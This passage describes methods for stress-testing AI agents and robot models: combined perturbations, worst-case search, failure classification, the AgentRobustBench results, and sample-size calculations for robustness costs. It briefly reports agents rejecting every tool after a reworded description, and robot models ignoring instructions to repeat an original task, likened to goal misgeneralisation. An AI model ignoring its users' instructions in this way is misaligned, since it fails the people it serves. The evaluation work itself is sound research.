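Real environments often differ from the nominal one in several ways at once. If two changes act independently, the fractions of the success rate that an agent retains under each should multiply. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) began by testing ten robot models on seven kinds of change to LIBERO tasks, one kind at a time. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1 per cent of the original tasks, 59.7 per cent with the camera moved and 37.2 per cent with the arm starting in a different position. It therefore retained 61 and 38 per cent of its original success rate, so with both changes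 together it should succeed about 23 per cent of the time if they act independently.

Fei and colleagues then tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes drawn from six kinds, leaving out reworded instructions, with 2,000 trials for each condition. Their measure of interaction is zero exactly when the share of performance kept under both changes equals the product of the shares kept under each alone. It was consistently negative, so combined changes did more damage than the separate tests predicted. Testing one change at a time will probably overestimate how well such a model copes with several at once.

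Testers learn little from combining changes if one of them alone already brings the score close to zero. Zhou and colleagues combined typing errors with a misleading tool label and found 6.9 per cent accuracy, the same as with the label alone. Typing errors might still lower the accuracy of an agent that copes better with misleading labels.

Some tests should also use kinds of environment that the agent never met in training. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 demonstrations from the same software that generated their tests. Success rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent across all the tests, and from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent when the camera was moved. Even with this training, success from new starting positions was only 30.3 per cent. The individual scenes may have been new to the model, but it had trained on the same kinds of change, so the results don't show how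 it would handle kinds that the software doesn't produce.

Newer models do better on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model called ABot-M0 scores 96.8 per cent on LIBERO and 80.0 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. The LIBERO-Plus score matches the overall score of Fei and colleagues' model, but it's better evidence of general robustness because ABot-M0 wasn't trained on the perturbations. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses its movements relative to the camera's view, and reports 66.0 per cent success from new starting positions.

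Testers would sensibly leave at least one whole kind of perturbation out of training. For the kinds used in training, they can also test values beyond the training range and report those scores separately.

### Search for the worst cases

A fixed list of perturbations can easily miss the environment in which an agent does worst. A tester can search for that environment by starting from the lowest-scoring settings found so far, trying random variations and combinations of them, and keeping the worst for another round. An adversary like those used in adversarial training can also do the search, provided the agent under test is no longer learning.

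A search for environments where an agent fails tends to find impossible ones, where any agent would fail. Before counting a failure as brittleness, the tester should confirm that a specialist policy, a scripted solution or a person can solve the task. If nobody can find a solution, the tester should put the task in a separate group, since it may still be solvable.

Chance also makes an agent look worse in its lowest-scoring environment than it really is. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 70 per cent in each of 20 environments and the tester runs 50 attempts in each. Each measured score has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the lowest of the 20 will be around 58 per cent on average, even though the agent is no weaker in that environment than in the others. The tester can remove this bias by running the worst environments again with new seeds and reporting only the new scores.

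The result also depends on the limits of the search. *OccuBench* (2026) inserted faults into simulated professional tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5 per cent of them with one fault and 60.2 per cent with four. Lengthening each fault from one round of interaction to four lowered the score from 67.8 to 57.9. A tester who stopped at one fault would report a different worst case from one who went on to four, so the limits should be based on conditions the agent could realistically meet.

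### Classify the failures

Two agents with the same score may need different repairs. Zhou and colleagues sorted failures by whether the model wrote nothing, wrote text without a usable tool call, or made the wrong call. Their published examples show why someone should also read the outputs. One model responded to a time-out by requesting an access token from the user that it already had. In another task, the same model rejected every tool as unsuitable after the researchers reworded only a tool's description.

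The scoring software can create false failures. If it doesn't recognise a valid tool call because of unusual punctuation, the model will appear to have stopped without making one. Zhou and colleagues accept many formats for this reason, but a tester should still read a sample of the responses scored as missing a call.

In long tasks, a failure may appear well after its cause. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divided each of 620 scientific problems into 3 to 13 dependent turns and introduced errors such as an invalid premise or conflicting evidence. Agents often carried on for several turns before the error affected their work, and once it had spread to later turns, they were much more likely to stay wrong than to recover. Classifying failures by the final answer would not show where they began.

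Xu and colleagues traced 30 failures of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to the first visible error. The model usually accepted the altered information and often passed it on without checking. It had solved the unaltered versions of all these tasks, but it may not do so every time, so some of the 30 could be ordinary run-to-run failures. With another model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. A false description causes no error message, so the agent gets no warning that the description is wrong.

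Successful attempts can also be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT seemed fairly robust to reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues deleted the instructions. On one of the four groups of tasks, its success rate hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task. The models had learned to ignore the instructions, much as the CoinRun agents in work on goal misgeneralisation ignored the coin.

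Success rates also do not show whether an agent needs more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) to complete a task. In Xu and colleagues' tests, perturbation raised Hunyuan-3-High's mean token use per successful attempt by 73 per cent. The median hardly changed, so a small number of very long attempts caused the increase.

### AgentRobustBench as a worked case

Zhou and colleagues built AgentRobustBench from 199 tasks in five existing tool-use tests. They linked each of its 22 perturbations to a documented software failure or a published finding, though for four of them the link is looser. They tested 21 models, most of them with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. These are the losses in percentage points, averaged over the models:

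| Perturbations | Kinds | Average loss | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy text | 4 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Added tools | 6 | 15 | −1 to 20 |
| Misleading tool metadata | 6 | 41 | 32 to 51 |
| Runtime errors | 6 | 29 | 17 to 58 |

Larger models were not consistently more robust. Qwen3-32B lost 38 points to runtime errors, compared with 29 for Qwen3-8B. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on example answers lost the most, 58 points, while its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning lost 32.

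Effects varied widely within each group. Typing errors lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, while reworded tool descriptions usually had almost no effect. Qwen3-14B lost 2 points when its first tool call timed out and 62 points when the service rejected its credentials. Part of the 62-point loss may not be brittleness, because the test rewards repeating the rejected call.

The 41-point loss from misleading metadata is probably an overestimate as well. Two of the six kinds add a tool with an abbreviated name and count it as the only right answer. In one published example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the original tool for finding capitals is still available. A model that called that tool would answer the question but fail the test. No model scored above 22 per cent on either kind, which may reflect a fault in the test rather than in the models. Without these two kinds, the average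 loss falls to 31 points, and o4-mini's falls from 33 to 13.

The comparison also uses different sets of tasks. Not every task supports misleading metadata, so each kind of misleading metadata covers 116 tasks on average, but Zhou and colleagues subtract those scores from accuracy on all 199. The calculated loss is therefore too large if the missing tasks are easier than the rest, and too small if they are harder. A tester can avoid this by calculating the nominal score on only the tasks that were perturbed.

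The suite does show how perturbations can change a ranking. LoopTool-32B and MUA-RL-32B are both models trained to use tools:

| Accuracy | LoopTool-32B | MUA-RL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal tasks | 0.779 | 0.683 |
| All perturbed tasks | 0.508 | 0.527 |
| Noisy text | 0.745 | 0.656 |
| Added tools | 0.659 | 0.694 |
| Misleading metadata | 0.270 | 0.286 |
| Runtime errors | 0.383 | 0.466 |

LoopTool's lead of almost 10 points on nominal tasks disappears under perturbation, where MUA-RL leads by only 0.019. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.017, which is probably too small because Zhou and colleagues treated all 3,522 perturbed tasks as independent, when they are variations on the same 199. The results therefore don't show that MUA-RL is better overall. LoopTool is still ahead by 9 points when the text is noisy, and MUA-RL is ahead by 8 when tools return errors, so the choice between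 them depends on which problem is more common in use.

### Frontier agents and longer tasks

AgentRobustBench covers single-turn tasks, where an agent has little opportunity to recover but also little opportunity for errors to build up. Xu and colleagues' tests are closer to how people use large agents. They altered the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions by removing information, adding irrelevant information or making it wrong. These are six of the ten models:

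| Model | APEX-Agents, nominal | APEX-Agents, perturbed | Toolathlon, nominal | Toolathlon, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |

All ten models lost performance on both sets of tasks. More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. Kimi-K3 kept almost all of its score on APEX-Agents but lost more than a quarter on Toolathlon, so robustness in one setting did not reliably predict robustness in another. Lyu and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy under normal conditions sometimes lost more under perturbation.

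Each set contains only 25 tasks. If a model attempts each nominal task once, a score of 88 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest nominal score on APEX-Agents and the largest drop. A lucky nominal run could have contributed to both, though luck is unlikely to explain the whole 41-point drop.

Rabanser and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion to Zhou and colleagues about which changes matter. Most of their models handled tool faults and changed data formats well, while reworded instructions separated the robust models from the brittle ones. Differences between the tests could explain this. Rabanser and colleagues used larger models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave each fault a 20 per cent chance of occurring, and let agents work over many steps. In AgentRobustBench, the first call always failed and the model had one more turn.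 "Robust to tool errors" therefore means little without the error rate and the number of chances to recover.

In OccuBench, faults that gave no explicit error message were the hardest condition for agents overall. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 71.5 to 53.9 per cent under these faults.

### Measure the price of robustness

None of these tests shows whether training on variation lowered an agent's peak performance. Finding out requires a narrowly trained agent for comparison, and the two agents should differ only in their training distribution.

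1. Start both agents from the same model or the same kind of random network, and use the same algorithm, inputs and reward. Spend equal effort on tuning the settings for each, because a learning rate chosen for one distribution may suit the other badly.

2. Give both the same amount of compute. Equal numbers of steps may not be enough, since perturbed episodes can be longer. Then continue both runs until their nominal scores stop rising, to separate a lasting loss from slower learning.

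3. Choose the saved version of each agent by the same rule. Choosing the varied agent by its perturbed score and the narrow agent by its nominal score would exaggerate the price.

4. Train each agent several times with different random seeds.

5. Test all the agents on the same nominal tasks, which neither kind of agent trained on, with the same harness and sampling settings.

Zhou and colleagues followed much of this when they compared ToolRL-DR with ordinary training. However, the narrow agent was a public model trained by another team, and there was only one training run per distribution. With 199 nominal tasks, the difference between the two agents' scores has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, if the scores are treated as independent. The result is therefore compatible with no loss of nominal performance, a substantial loss or a gain.

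### How many tests a small loss requires

Suppose the narrow agent succeeds 65 per cent of the time and the varied agent 62 per cent. The usual formula for the number of independent tests per agent is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss. Here the formula gives

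n = 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.2356) / 0.0009 ≈ 4,000.

The number rises steeply as the loss gets smaller:

| Loss from 65 per cent | Tests per agent |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 370 |
| 5 points | 1,500 |
| 3 points | 4,000 |
| 1 point | 36,000 |

With 199 tests per agent, the loss would have to be about 14 points for the same 80 per cent chance of detection. A real 3-point loss would produce a significant result only about one time in ten. Finding no difference in a small test is therefore very weak evidence that robustness involves no loss of performance.

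Comparing the agents task by task can reduce the number of tasks needed. Only tasks that one agent solves and the other fails help show which is better. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared robot models this way on 1,506 shared LIBERO-Plus tasks. Among those with a moved camera, the new model alone solved 71 and the baseline alone solved 9, a clear difference. About 1,700 shared tasks are enough to detect a 3-point loss if the agents' results differ on 20 per cent of them, and about 870 if they differ on 10 per cent.

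Adding new tasks helps more than repeating the same ones. Running 200 tasks twenty times gives 4,000 results, which can show precisely how the agents compare on those 200 tasks, but the agents might still compare differently on others.

Testing each trained agent more thoroughly can't make up for too few training runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across training runs, detecting a 3-point loss takes at least seven runs of each kind. Wang and colleagues' ordinary WebShop runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so detecting the same loss would take about 34 of each kind.

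A developer who wants to show that the loss in performance is small should decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable. If the limit is 3 points, the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss must lie below 3. Even if the true loss is zero, the developer needs about 4,000 independent tests per agent for an 80 per cent chance of meeting this standard. A developer who can't run that many tests can still publish the interval to show how large a loss remains possible.
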